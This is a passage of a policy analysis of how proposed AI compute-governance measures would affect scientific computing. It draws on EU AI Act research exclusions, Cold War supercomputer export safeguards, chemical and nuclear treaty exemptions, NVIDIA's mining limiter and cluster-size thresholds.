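Many critics think the sole-purpose test is too narrow for the way scientists now work. Meszaros and colleagues note that some public funders require universities to have a company as a partner, and that others require researchers to share their results with industry. Researchers also give climate and disease models to governments and charities without any commercial aim. If hydrologists use a flood model for research and a water company uses it to operate a reservoir, the model no longer has a sole purpose, and the company's use might count as high-risk because it concerns critical infrastructure.

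Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, add that small research centres are the least able to cope with an unclear rule because they often have no compliance staff. They think the research provisions of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, created bureaucratic hurdles, and they expect the Act to do the same. Wernick and Meding also use the GDPR as a precedent, and put the chance that the Act will influence research above 50%. They think university lawyers will advise against publishing models even where the Act would allow it.

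These are forecasts from legal analysis, and nobody has yet measured how many projects the Act has delayed or stopped. The comparison with the GDPR may exaggerate the danger, because the GDPR applies as soon as a researcher handles personal data, whereas the AI Act does not regulate most development. Wernick and Meding themselves think research organisations are unlikely to be a priority for enforcement.

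The best reply to the critics is that Article 2(8) already protects most of the research in mixed projects. A mixed project can train, test and discard any number of models in the laboratory, whoever funds the work. Duties begin only when the result leaves development, and even then they are heavy only for certain kinds of AI. A missed cancer harms the patient just as much whether the system came from a university or a company, so there is good reason to hold both to the same standard. However, this reply doesn't resolve the hydrologists' case, because their model has left development and serves two purposes at once.

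Other critics worry that the exclusions are too easy to abuse. A company could describe commercial development as science to delay the cost of complying, which lawyers call regulatory arbitrage. Meszaros and colleagues describe several ways to do this. In one, a device in a hospital room silently records consultations and sends them to a laboratory, where the developer tests its predictions on them while claiming that the system has never left the lab. In another, a developer splits a diagnostic system into parts, gets approval to test one of them on patients, and secretly uses the results to test the rest.

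Meszaros and colleagues doubt that such schemes would succeed, because the Act applies to AI systems that affect people in the EU, wherever the developer keeps them. Article 2(6) also requires both development and use to be purely scientific, so a company loses the exclusion when it moves its "research" model into a product. Pistillo considers how an AI company might claim the exclusion for models it uses internally to build better models, and concludes that Article 2(6) probably does not cover research aimed at improving products.

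This answer works well for a law that mainly governs what reaches the public, because a company that mislabels its training run gains some time but still has to comply before it sells anything. It would work much less well for a rule meant to catch dangerous training while it is happening, because the run would be over before anyone discovered the false label. A chip regulator that adopted the sole-purpose test would therefore have more reason than the EU to worry about companies falsely labeling their training runs as research.

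Both groups of critics could be right, because the test can be too strict for hydrologists who share a finished model and too lenient towards a company that has not released anything yet. Meszaros and colleagues propose clearer definitions and transparency requirements for research projects with private partners. These would give honest partnerships clear rules to follow and make it harder to disguise a product as university research.

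### Rebutting the compute presumption

The Act does use computation in one place. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and therefore classifies it as having systemic risk. The provider, who developed the model and places it on the market, then has extra duties, such as evaluating the model for serious risks and reducing them.

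Article 52, as enacted in 2024, sets out how a provider can contest the result:

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission that a model meets the threshold, or will meet it | Provider | Two weeks from meeting it or knowing that it will |
| Argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk | Provider | With the notification |
| Accept or reject the argument | Commission | None |
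| Designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds | Commission | None |
| Ask for reassessment of a designation | Provider | Six months or more after the designation, or after the last refusal |

The notice can fall due before training begins. The climate centre would need its whole machine for about 146 days to reach the threshold, so it would know from its plans that the run would cross it. If the centre gave notice at the planning stage, the Commission would have nearly five months to consider its arguments before the run reached the threshold.

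Many scientific models would not need this procedure, because the presumption applies only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines as able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude, for example, a model built only for weather modelling, even if it was trained with a lot of computation. The definition also leaves out models that their developers use only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A university that trained a huge language model for its own experiments and never released it would therefore have a good argument that Article 52 does not apply to it.

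A rebuttal would matter most to a scientific group planning to release a large model with broad abilities, for example one that reads papers, writes code and designs experiments. The group would accept the FLOP count but would have to supply evidence that this particular model is harmless despite its size. The word "exceptionally" suggests that few such arguments should succeed. But the group can present its arguments at the outset, and the Commission has to consider them before rejecting them.

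Reassessment is less like an ordinary appeal. Its wording covers only models that the Commission has designated under its own power, so a provider that loses a rebuttal may not be able to use it. The request must also give new reasons that have arisen since the designation. This helps a provider whose model has become less worrying, perhaps because much stronger ones are now common, but not one whose complaint is that the Commission misread the evidence. In that case, the provider would probably have to go to the EU's General Court, normally within two months.

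The Commission decides both the rebuttal and the reassessment, much as the head of BIS decides appeals against his own agency's refusals. The delays are tolerable because a mistaken classification means more paperwork and testing for the provider but does not by itself stop its computers. A six-month wait would be far too long for the monsoon simulation, which takes ten days. A regulator with the power to throttle chips could copy the early rebuttal, but it would need a much faster way to correct its own mistakes.

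There is little experience to draw on yet. According to EUbusiness, the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the arguments of providers who tried to stay off it. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how often providers have attempted a rebuttal or what grounds might succeed.

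### Why a chip regulator could not simply copy the exclusions

An exemption like Article 2(8), which covers development work done before a model goes on the market, would make a chip rule pointless. Training is such work, so the exemption would cover practically every training run the rule was meant to catch, including those of the largest AI companies.

A hardware-enabled governance scheme could in principle copy Article 2(6), but the exemption depends on purpose, which telemetry cannot show. Suppose the university laboratory and the enzyme company each train the same protein model, with the same code and data, on 256 H100s for 20 days. The power draw, memory traffic and network traffic would be the same. Article 2(6) could exempt the university's finished model but would not exempt the company's. Neither a better detector nor reading the code would help, because the two differ only in what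 they intend to do with the model.

Timing makes the exclusion harder to apply, because Article 2(6) depends on how the finished AI is put into service, and a training run may be flagged long before that happens. An official reviewing the flag could only ask about plans. The best evidence would be documents such as the grant agreement, any contract with a company and the laboratory's policy on releasing models. Somebody would have to read them, and even honest plans might change within months. Technical checks could perhaps confirm that a job ran as its owner had declared, but not why the owner wanted it.

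The EU avoids much of this work by letting researchers judge for themselves whether an exclusion applies. They don't have to register or wait for permission, so the exclusions are easy to use, but researchers have no assurance that a regulator will later agree with them. A computing centre that faced throttling would need that assurance before the job started, so it would have to declare its purpose in advance.

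A purpose test would come too late to help the monsoon simulation much. The simulation is outside the AI Act because it isn't AI, and it can run without an official approving that conclusion. If a detector wrongly flagged it, the centre would first have to prove that it was not training a model. An exemption for scientific AI would not settle whether it was, but an exemption for all scientific computing could make that proof unnecessary.

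## What earlier controls did with scientific users

Nobody has run a detector of AI training on working scientists' computing, but older controls raised similar problems. US officials let foreign scientists buy supercomputers on condition that somebody watched what they ran. Chemical and nuclear treaties let researchers keep small amounts of weapons material. NVIDIA sold graphics cards that detected cryptocurrency mining and slowed it. Each control came with a promise to leave legitimate work alone, and the record shows how far scientists could rely on that promise.

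### The Cray that tracked the monsoon

The United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, agreed a Supercomputer Safeguard Plan in 1984 to control sales to other countries. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that it worked for a few years. Early supercomputers were large and few and needed long-term support from the manufacturer, so buying or running one in secret was difficult.

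India wanted a two-processor Cray X-MP, which Washington considered too powerful. In October 1987 India settled for a lesser system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The buyer, a weather forecasting centre called NCMRWF, says its one-processor Cray arrived in March 1989. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the United States sold the machine under strict conditions and kept it under direct US security until 1994.

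Those conditions did restrict who used the machine. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach 1993) cites an Indian press report from May 1992 about aeronautical engineers who wanted to use the weather centre's Cray for work on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. The centre turned them away and the forecasters kept their computer, which was the purpose of the safeguards. But the engineers were apparently open about what they wanted, so the incident doesn't show whether anyone would have caught a user who lied.

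A second Indian buyer fared worse. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, and US officials then argued for two years about how to safeguard it. India withdrew in December 1992, and the institute never received a refusal that it could contest. By March 1993 the computer was in Cray's Wisconsin factory, where staff used it to test replacement parts.

India spent another $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, by linking up to 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, though far behind Cray's best. It cost $350,000, and universities in Canada, Britain and Germany bought it too. No US conditions applied to the Param, so India was free to use it in its nuclear programme. Gary Milhollin, who ran a think tank opposed to nuclear proliferation,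 still considered the policy a success because it was supposed to make things difficult for India.

A chip regulator has less reason to be satisfied with such a result. If long delays push scientists towards chips without a monitoring mechanism, the regulator can no longer see their honest work or anything else that runs on those chips.

Universities were also harder to approve than weather centres, because they do many kinds of research. In 1989 the United States refused Cray a licence to supply Technion, an Israeli university, because of research there, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. A later Cray computer was intended for a computing centre that connected Israel's leading universities, including Technion.

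### Thirty-six possible conditions

By 2001, the Export Administration Regulations' *Control Policy* listed 36 safeguard conditions from which officials could choose for each licence. If they imposed the strictest ones on a university, a scientist who wanted to run a simulation would go through the following steps.

1. She applies to a peer review group with experts from every department that may use the machine. The group recommends whether to accept her project and sets a limit on its computing resources. Security staff and a technical committee, which includes an employee of the exporter, then have to agree.
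2. She writes and tests her program in a "development mode", in which the exporter's staff help to limit the resources she can use.
3. Security staff and the exporter's representatives certify the finished program. It can then run in "production mode" with the machine's full resources, but she can no longer change it.
4. The computer records how each production job behaves, so that staff can build a statistical profile of the program. They check the logs daily and can inspect any program, suspend a run or examine its output.
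5. The peer review group reports every month on runs that exceeded their limits. An independent consultant audits the machine every quarter at the owner's expense, and US officials can inspect it at short notice.

This is a declared-workload allowlist backed by human review, on a single machine. In development mode, a doctoral student who changes her code every afternoon can test it without a new certificate each time, but she still needs approval for each change before a full-size run. The statistical profile would help staff notice a program that behaved unlike its earlier runs, although the regulations don't specify how large a difference should count.

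The 36 conditions give users no way to contest a suspended run or a refused password, and they set no deadline for restarting a job. A scientist whose legitimate run was stopped could only try to persuade the people who had stopped it.

Banks and other businesses got easier terms than scientists. Computers dedicated to "non-scientific and non-technical" business, such as insurance, hotel reservations or mailing lists, usually qualified for fewer conditions. This made some sense, because a reservation system rarely lets users run their own programs. Like the 2026 exclusion for recommender systems, this policy eased the rules for commercial computing that officials considered harmless, but not for science.

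Probably few buyers faced all 36 conditions. BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* describes a later standard plan in which the owner's security staff inspected programs "as necessary", kept usage records for two years and accepted visits at short notice. The plan didn't require the exporter to station staff on site or certify each program. According to BIS, about 90% of licences for the countries of concern came with this plan.

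BIS removed the list of 36 from its regulations in April 2006, when the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* replaced the old measure of computer speed. But exporters must still attach a signed safeguard plan when they apply to send high-performance computers to countries of concern. They must also describe the intended use, and BIS rejects "research" and "scientific uses" as too vague.

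### Reading a weather computer's logs

In 1991 a joint study by the US and Russian academies of sciences proposed that US officials monitor detailed logs from American computers in Russia. Zaphiris Christidis, an IBM engineer interviewed by The Next Platform, later did something similar in Beijing, where he looked after the company's machines at the China Meteorological Administration. The US export licence for one of them, which ran at 1.65 petaflops, required a US citizen to check its logs.

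Each log entry included the program's name and how long it ran. Every three months Christidis sorted the programs into categories, calculated statistics and sent a report to IBM's Washington office, which passed it to the government. Officials from the US embassy and the Defense Department sometimes visited to ask what the machine was doing. Christidis never found anything that looked suspicious.

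This arrangement placed very little burden on scientists. The forecasts ran at full speed, and one person, who already knew the weather programs because he tuned them, read the records afterwards. But such logs are weak evidence of innocence because, as Christidis pointed out, nobody running a forbidden program would name the file after a nuclear explosion. The account also comes from a single witness, whose employer wanted to keep selling to China.

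Reviewing logs after the fact can be fast enough if the forbidden activity is slow. The hypothetical climate centre would need 146 days to reach the EU's threshold, so a reviewer who came every three months would arrive before it finished. The same reviewer would come far too late to catch a frontier developer who needed only three days.

### What inspectors could establish

In January 1996 the United States stopped requiring licences for many supercomputer sales to civilian buyers in countries of concern. Exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. The number of computer licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress.

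In 1997 several American supercomputers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without a licence. Russia's atomic energy ministry had first said it wanted supercomputers for environmental modelling. Its minister later admitted that one would help to "confirm the reliability" of the country's nuclear weapons, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*. Regulators therefore have a precedent for worrying that someone will use science as a cover.

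Congress responded by requiring a quick check before each sale. The exporter notified the Commerce Department, and the sale could go ahead unless another agency objected within ten days (Federal Register, 1998). GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 938 notices in just over a year. The agencies let 828 sales, or 88%, proceed without a licence. They objected to 101, and the other nine notices were incomplete.

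Those 101 sales then needed licences. Officials approved 16 applications, refused six and returned 79 "without action", usually because information was missing or the exporter withdrew. GAO notes that returning an application in effect blocked the export, and a licensing officer recalled very few resubmissions. Counting only refusals would give six blocked sales instead of 85. A chip regulator could undercount blocked work in the same way if it left out scientists who gave up on a flagged job before a decision.

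The same law required officials to visit every exported machine above a certain speed. GAO gives the results for the first year:

| Destination | Machines exported | Machines visited | Share visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 | 36% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

The gap in China came mostly from timing and paperwork and had little to do with how suspicious the buyers were. China allowed no such visits before June 1998, by which time 105 of the machines had been shipped. Another 82 were shipped later but lacked a Chinese certificate that the two governments' agreement required. Three requests were still waiting at the embassy.

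The 104 completed visits all had favourable results, but an unfinished check found that two computers had apparently gone to a military user. A visiting official looked for the machine's serial number, asked what it was for and who could use it remotely, and noted whether the security seemed excessive for a commercial site. Such a visit could reveal that a computer had disappeared, but was much less likely to reveal that a weather centre was lending its machine to weapons designers at night. GAO concluded in May 2000 testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that traditional visits did not verify what a computer was used for.

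A regulator could more easily inspect registered facilities at home, where no foreign government could keep it out. It would still need enough inspectors for the number of sites, and they would have to examine job records and programs as well as count machines. The Commerce Department warned GAO that it would soon be unable to visit every machine because powerful computers were becoming cheaper, but it offered no analysis of when that would happen. The official threshold for a supercomputer had already risen tenfold in 1993, after manufacturers of ordinary workstations found that their products met the old one.

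### A hundred grams of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention puts its strictest limits on Schedule 1 chemicals, which include sarin, mustard gas and the poison ricin. Some have legitimate uses. Nitrogen mustard, for example, is also a cancer drug. The convention lists research and medicine among its ["purposes not prohibited"], in the text that NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, publishes. How closely anyone checks a laboratory depends on how much it makes:

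| Schedule 1 chemicals made in a year | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Under 100 grams at one laboratory, for research, medicine or pharmacy | No declaration or inspection under the convention |
| From 100 grams to 10 kilograms at one facility, for the same purposes | Government approval, declaration and inspection |
| Up to 10 kilograms at one further facility, for protection against chemical weapons | Government approval, declaration and inspection |
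| Larger amounts | Only at one small, declared facility in the country |

A country may not hold more than one tonne in total for all these purposes, or acquire more than that in a year.

Laboratories just above the 100-gram limit face much more paperwork than those below it. OPCW (2020), from the organisation that carries out the convention, says a country planning a new facility of the largest kind must declare it at least 180 days before work begins and include an equipment inventory and detailed diagrams. US rules require 200 days' notice from any laboratory that expects to make more than 100 grams. A laboratory that needs 120 grams for an experiment must therefore wait more than six months, while the convention imposes no wait on one that needs 80 grams.

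A gram limit is easier to check than a purpose because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. If two laboratories each make 80 grams of nitrogen mustard, one to study tumours and the other to poison somebody, the quantity to be checked is the same. A chemist can tell in advance, without a lawyer, whether she will exceed the limit, and an inspector can compare the ingredients she bought with her stocks and waste. To check her purpose, the inspector would have to read her plans and guess whether she intended to follow them.

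The convention bans chemical weapons according to purpose, whatever the quantity, so the poisoner's 80 grams are still illegal. The gram limit only decides which laboratories have to declare themselves. NACWC's text exempts small laboratories from both declaration and verification, so the convention creates no international record of how many rely on the exemption or whether any have abused it.

The limit also applies to each laboratory separately. Twenty laboratories making 99 grams each could produce nearly two kilograms without declaring any of it. A chip rule with a per-job limit would have the same weakness, because a developer could split one large training run into many small jobs.

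Governments have sometimes adjusted rules that got in scientists' way. US companies normally have to give 45 days' notice before sending a Schedule 1 chemical to another country. For five milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use, they have to give only three days' notice, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006). Saxitoxin is a poison that accumulates in shellfish, and public health laboratories need tiny amounts of it to calibrate their tests. The exception limits both the purpose and the quantity, and the quantity is so small that lying about the purpose would do little harm.

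### A kilogram of plutonium

Nuclear safeguards limit the total amount of nuclear material that can be exempted in each country. Under INFCIRC/153, the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) model agreement, countries without nuclear weapons let inspectors keep account of their nuclear material, but a government can ask the agency to exempt some of it.

Paragraph 36 allows exemptions by type and use for gram quantities of nuclear material in instrument sensors, recoverable material in non-nuclear activities, and plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238, an isotope that generates too much heat to be practical for weapons. NRC's *§ 75.26 Exemption from IAEA safeguards* lists much the same three types for the United States, where the government requests the exemption.

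Paragraph 37 exempts material by quantity, whatever its peaceful use. The exempted material in a country may not exceed:

- 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined;
- 10 tonnes of natural uranium, together with depleted uranium containing more than 0.5% uranium-235;
- 20 tonnes of more depleted uranium;
- 20 tonnes of thorium.

Material counts toward the 1-kilogram limit according to how useful it would be for a bomb. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as its weight multiplied by its enrichment, and less enriched uranium counts as its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment. Five kilograms of uranium enriched to 20% would use up the whole allowance, as would 20 kilograms enriched to 10%.

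The IAEA uses eight kilograms as the approximate amount of plutonium from which someone might make a first bomb. Even if a country diverted the full kilogram that can be exempted, it would have only about an eighth of that amount. A separate limit for each laboratory could not guarantee this. The drawback is that a country's scientists share one allowance, so if one institute has 900 grams exempted, only 100 grams remain for everyone else.

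Countries that accept the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors more information, must still report where they keep material exempted under paragraph 37 and what they use it for.

In computing, checking the number of chips and the running time is roughly equivalent to weighing the material. The 512 H100s in the monsoon simulation can perform at most 4.4 × 10²³ half-precision operations in ten days, less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Even if they used faster 8-bit arithmetic throughout, they would stay below a tenth. An official could dismiss a flag on that job after these two checks, without deciding whether it was training.

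The comparison fails when several jobs are part of the same training run. Unlike plutonium, a partly trained model can be copied, so a developer can save it and continue training in another data centre. A compute limit would therefore need a way to add up related jobs, and proposals to exempt small AI clusters face the same difficulty.

### A graphics card that recognised mining

In 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards that NVIDIA wanted to sell to gamers. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3080 Ti Nerfs Not Only Ethereum Hash Rate* describes the company's plan to limit mining on its gaming cards and offer miners a separate product. The limited cards, called Lite Hash Rate, were supposed to detect and slow down the mining of Ethereum, then the main currency mined on graphics cards. NVIDIA promised to cut mining speed by about 50% without affecting games or other applications,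 according to Puget Systems' *NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate GPU Performance*.

Early tests supported the promise. The Chinese website Expreview measured about 21 million mining calculations a second on a limited RTX 3060, which Tom's Hardware's *Tests Preview Limits of Nvidia's Crypto-Limited RTX 3060 LHR, RTX 3080 Ti* puts at half the speed of an unlimited card. Expreview found no difference in games, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3080 Ti, 3060 LHR Tested in Cryptomining Workloads* (2021).

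This shows that a company can sell chips that recognise a workload and throttle it automatically. But Ethereum mining was much easier to recognise than AI training is. Every miner had to run the same algorithm or the network would reject the results, whereas developers train many kinds of models in different ways. Games also have little in common with mining, but a climate simulation can share several features with AI training.

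One user's tests of an RTX 3080 Ti found that the limiter slowed the mining of two currencies besides Ethereum, Ethereum Classic and Ergo, but not a third, Conflux, according to Guru3D's *RTX 3080 Ti mining limiter also affects other cryptocurrencies*. The people affected were still miners, so this is weak evidence about wrong flags in science, but it shows that a throttle can reach beyond the workload its maker first named and that users may have to discover this for themselves.

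There is no well-documented case of the limiter slowing a scientific program. That is reassuring, but cases could have gone unreported, because reviewers mostly tested games and the limiter didn't tell users when it slowed a program. A student whose simulation ran at half speed might have blamed her own code.

A buyer whose harmless program was slowed could have complained only to the shop or NVIDIA's customer support. NVIDIA announced no way to register a harmless program in advance or contest a slowdown. Buyers could protect themselves by choosing a different model, and NVIDIA's data-centre chips had no limiter. A law that applied to every high-end chip would take that choice away.

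NVIDIA had a strong commercial reason to avoid wrong flags. A card that slowed popular games would have attracted bad reviews within days and cost the company sales among the gamers it was trying to please. A regulator would not have that incentive unless the law made it pay for its mistakes.

The first version of the limiter failed quickly. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that the replacement stopped restraining miners after about a year. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which removed the limiter's main purpose.

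Gamers lost little from the failure, except perhaps the chance to buy cheaper cards. Scientists could lose more under a mandatory AI rule. If developers who wanted to hide their training learned to defeat a throttle, it would still slow the simulations of honest users, who would have no reason to tamper with their chips.

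## Exempting small clusters and registered facilities

The most direct way to stop a monitoring scheme from interrupting science is to exempt scientific computers. Published proposals mostly base exemptions on size, so a site with too few chips to train a dangerous model faces no routine monitoring or throttling. A size limit protects a university department well but does little for the national centres that run the largest simulations. Their machines could also train a very large model, so these centres would need a conditional exemption.

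### Where proposals draw the line

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors first locate a country's AI chips, then exclude from monitoring every site that could not support a large training run, either because it has few AI chips or because its chips are of another kind. The owner would report what it has, and inspectors would visit to confirm it. They leave open whether monitoring should begin at 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents. They warn that developers may learn to train one model across many data centres, which could force inspectors to monitor sites with only about 5,000 chips.

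A draft treaty from the same organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets a far lower limit. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. To enforce this, it would require monitoring of every cluster with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

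Their examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer" and three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. The definition counts chips that share a location, even if they aren't connected. Read literally, it could cover a university building where the physics, chemistry and biology departments each own one such server.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in eight proposals, and two others give a figure for a site's speed. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence from 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 100 H100s, and Aguirre from 10¹⁸, or about 1,000. Both also cap a site's speed, at the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s for Miotti and colleagues and 100,000 for Aguirre. A research centre with 24,000 H100s would therefore need a licence under Aguirre's plan and be illegal under Miotti and colleagues' plan.

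A low limit also gives inspectors many more buildings to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. They also describe a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every one in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below, including a small university cluster. An authority would therefore struggle to find some of the sites that an exemption for small clusters would free from oversight.

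The draft treaty places heavy requirements on a centre above the limit. The imaginary climate centre, with its 2,000 H100s, would appear on a register that its government updates every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the treaty body's approval. Inspectors would continuously check how the centre uses its chips, and the centre would have to switch them off if the treaty body decided that its own methods could not rule out forbidden training. The treaty body could also restrict the traffic between chips, which would slow the monsoon simulation.

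Under one paragraph of the draft, the treaty body would vary its checks according to how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive the site is for national security. A centre that mostly runs simulations could argue for lighter checks on that basis, but the draft doesn't specify what they would be.

### Fitting only some chips

Governments could also exempt chips instead of sites. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposed device called a flexHEG, which puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. The second processor can prove what the chip has done or stop it from breaking a rule. Governments could require the device on all new data-centre AI chips or only on those meant for certain uses or users.

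*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends creating demand for such features through export rules and high-security government purchasing. If only exported American chips had to carry the device, a climate centre in Hamburg would get it but one in Colorado would not. Some scientists would be spared because of where they work, which is unrelated to how likely their simulations are to be flagged.

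Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer graphics cards, because intelligence agencies and inspectors would notice anyone using them on a large scale. That argument doesn't apply to supercomputing centres, which deliberately gather thousands of powerful chips in one place.

Chips without the device might still face oversight. Aarne and Petrie expect governments to register them, inspect them at random and perhaps ban large clusters of them. A centre that bought such chips to avoid throttling might therefore face more inspections. Aarne and Petrie would set a low size threshold for registration, because a register is cheap and would make it easier to add further oversight later. Scientists could reasonably accept registration but still worry about that further oversight.

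### What an exempt site could train

The risk of exempting a site depends on how quickly it could complete a forbidden training run. The calculation for 16 H100-equivalents has three steps.

1. At 40% utilisation, one H100-equivalent performs 0.4 × 989 trillion = 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.
2. Sixteen of them perform 16 × 3.96 × 10¹⁴ = 6.33 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.
3. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes 10²⁴ ÷ (6.33 × 10¹⁵) = 1.58 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

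A centre with 24,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size of the German research supercomputer JUPITER, performs 9.49 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at the same utilisation. It reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 122 days.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 293 days | 8 years | 80 years |
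| 1,000 | 29 days | 293 days | 8 years |
| 2,000 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 24,000 | 29 hours | 12 days | 122 days |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need only two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on an H100, and 50% utilisation. On either estimate, few developers would want to wait that long for a single model.

The same reasoning supports a much larger exemption if the training limit is higher. A regulator concerned only with runs above 10²⁶ FLOP could exempt sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents, which would take eight years to reach that limit. But giving the 24,000-chip centre the same five-year margin that the draft treaty gives 16 chips would require a training limit of about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 15 times the reporting threshold the United States once used.

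Small sites also pose more risk if a developer can combine them. Using a model, Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that a developer who linked many exempt clusters over ordinary internet connections could exceed every training limit in current or proposed rules, though the cost would rise steeply for the largest models. The figures for very large runs are uncertain because they extrapolate well beyond the largest published experiment of this kind.

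Rahman recommends limiting memory as well as computing capacity, and the draft treaty now includes a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. He expects it to burden few other users, because ordinary research workstations and eight-GPU servers stay below it. It could still affect university departments that use older chips. Under the computing limit alone, a department could own 50 A100s without registering them. The memory limit allows only 16, at 80 gigabytes each. A department with 30 would lose its exemption even though it has only about 60% of the permitted computing capacity.

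Better training methods also weaken a size limit. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and about two after two years to keep pace. At the high end, a single H100 would be over the limit within a year. Barnett accepts that lower limits would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

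Aarne and Petrie think governments can probably avoid lowering the exemption threshold each time fewer chips are needed to reach a given level of ability. Developers with the most chips also benefit from better methods, so they should stay ahead and could use their more capable models to help defend against weaker ones. This argument works if the main danger comes from whoever has the best model, but less well if some fixed ability, such as designing a biological weapon, is dangerous in anyone's hands.

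The disagreement matters to universities because they may keep a cluster for five years or more. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the size limit immediately, for 30 days, if waiting would pose a security risk, and its commentary mentions 8 H100-equivalents as a possible new limit. A cluster that was exempt when a department bought it could become covered while still under warranty.

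A size limit is a good way to protect small sites because it is easy to check and a single small cluster could do little harm with present methods. It doesn't justify exempting the largest scientific machines, which could cross the draft treaty's limit in a weekend.

### Conditions for a large scientific centre

A large centre's exemption has to depend on what inspectors can learn about its work. Suppose a law bans unapproved training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and requires chips to throttle automatically when a detector flags such a run. The 24,000-chip centre could be exempted on the following terms, which combine parts of the published proposals.

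| Question | Condition |
|---|---|
| Who may register? | Any owner, public or private, that can identify who ran each job and publishes how it allocates computing time |
| What does it report? | Its chips, their serial numbers and connections every 90 days; chip transfers 14 days ahead; any planned training run above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| What logs does it keep? | The user, chips, start and finish of each job; when each chip was on or off; the site's power use |
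| Who audits it? | An outside body that neither runs the centre nor decides on throttling |
| What ends the exemption? | Too much unexplained computing, an unreported large training run, an undeclared transfer of chips or a refused inspection |
| What does it lift? | Automatic throttling only; monitoring continues |

The audit would use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A centre records what its chips did, inspectors verify the records, and the centre shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to complete a forbidden run. The 24,000 chips provide about 210 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 7 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, but only 2.8 million with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. A cautious auditor would use the lower figure, so the centre would have to account for all but 1.3% of a year's computing.

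The limit of 2.8 million unexplained chip-hours should be cumulative, not yearly, because a developer could spread one run over several years. The smaller climate centre could leave 16% of a year's chip-hours unexplained before reaching that limit, so its records could be much less exact.

Under the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the large centre could leave only 0.13% of its yearly compute unexplained, or about 12 hours of the whole machine. Messer (2026), in *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency*, reports that programs running at the largest scales now go only hours between failures. Crashes and restarts could easily leave 12 hours a year that nobody can fully explain. With a limit that low, compute accounting would not be enough, and the centre would probably need inspectors on site.

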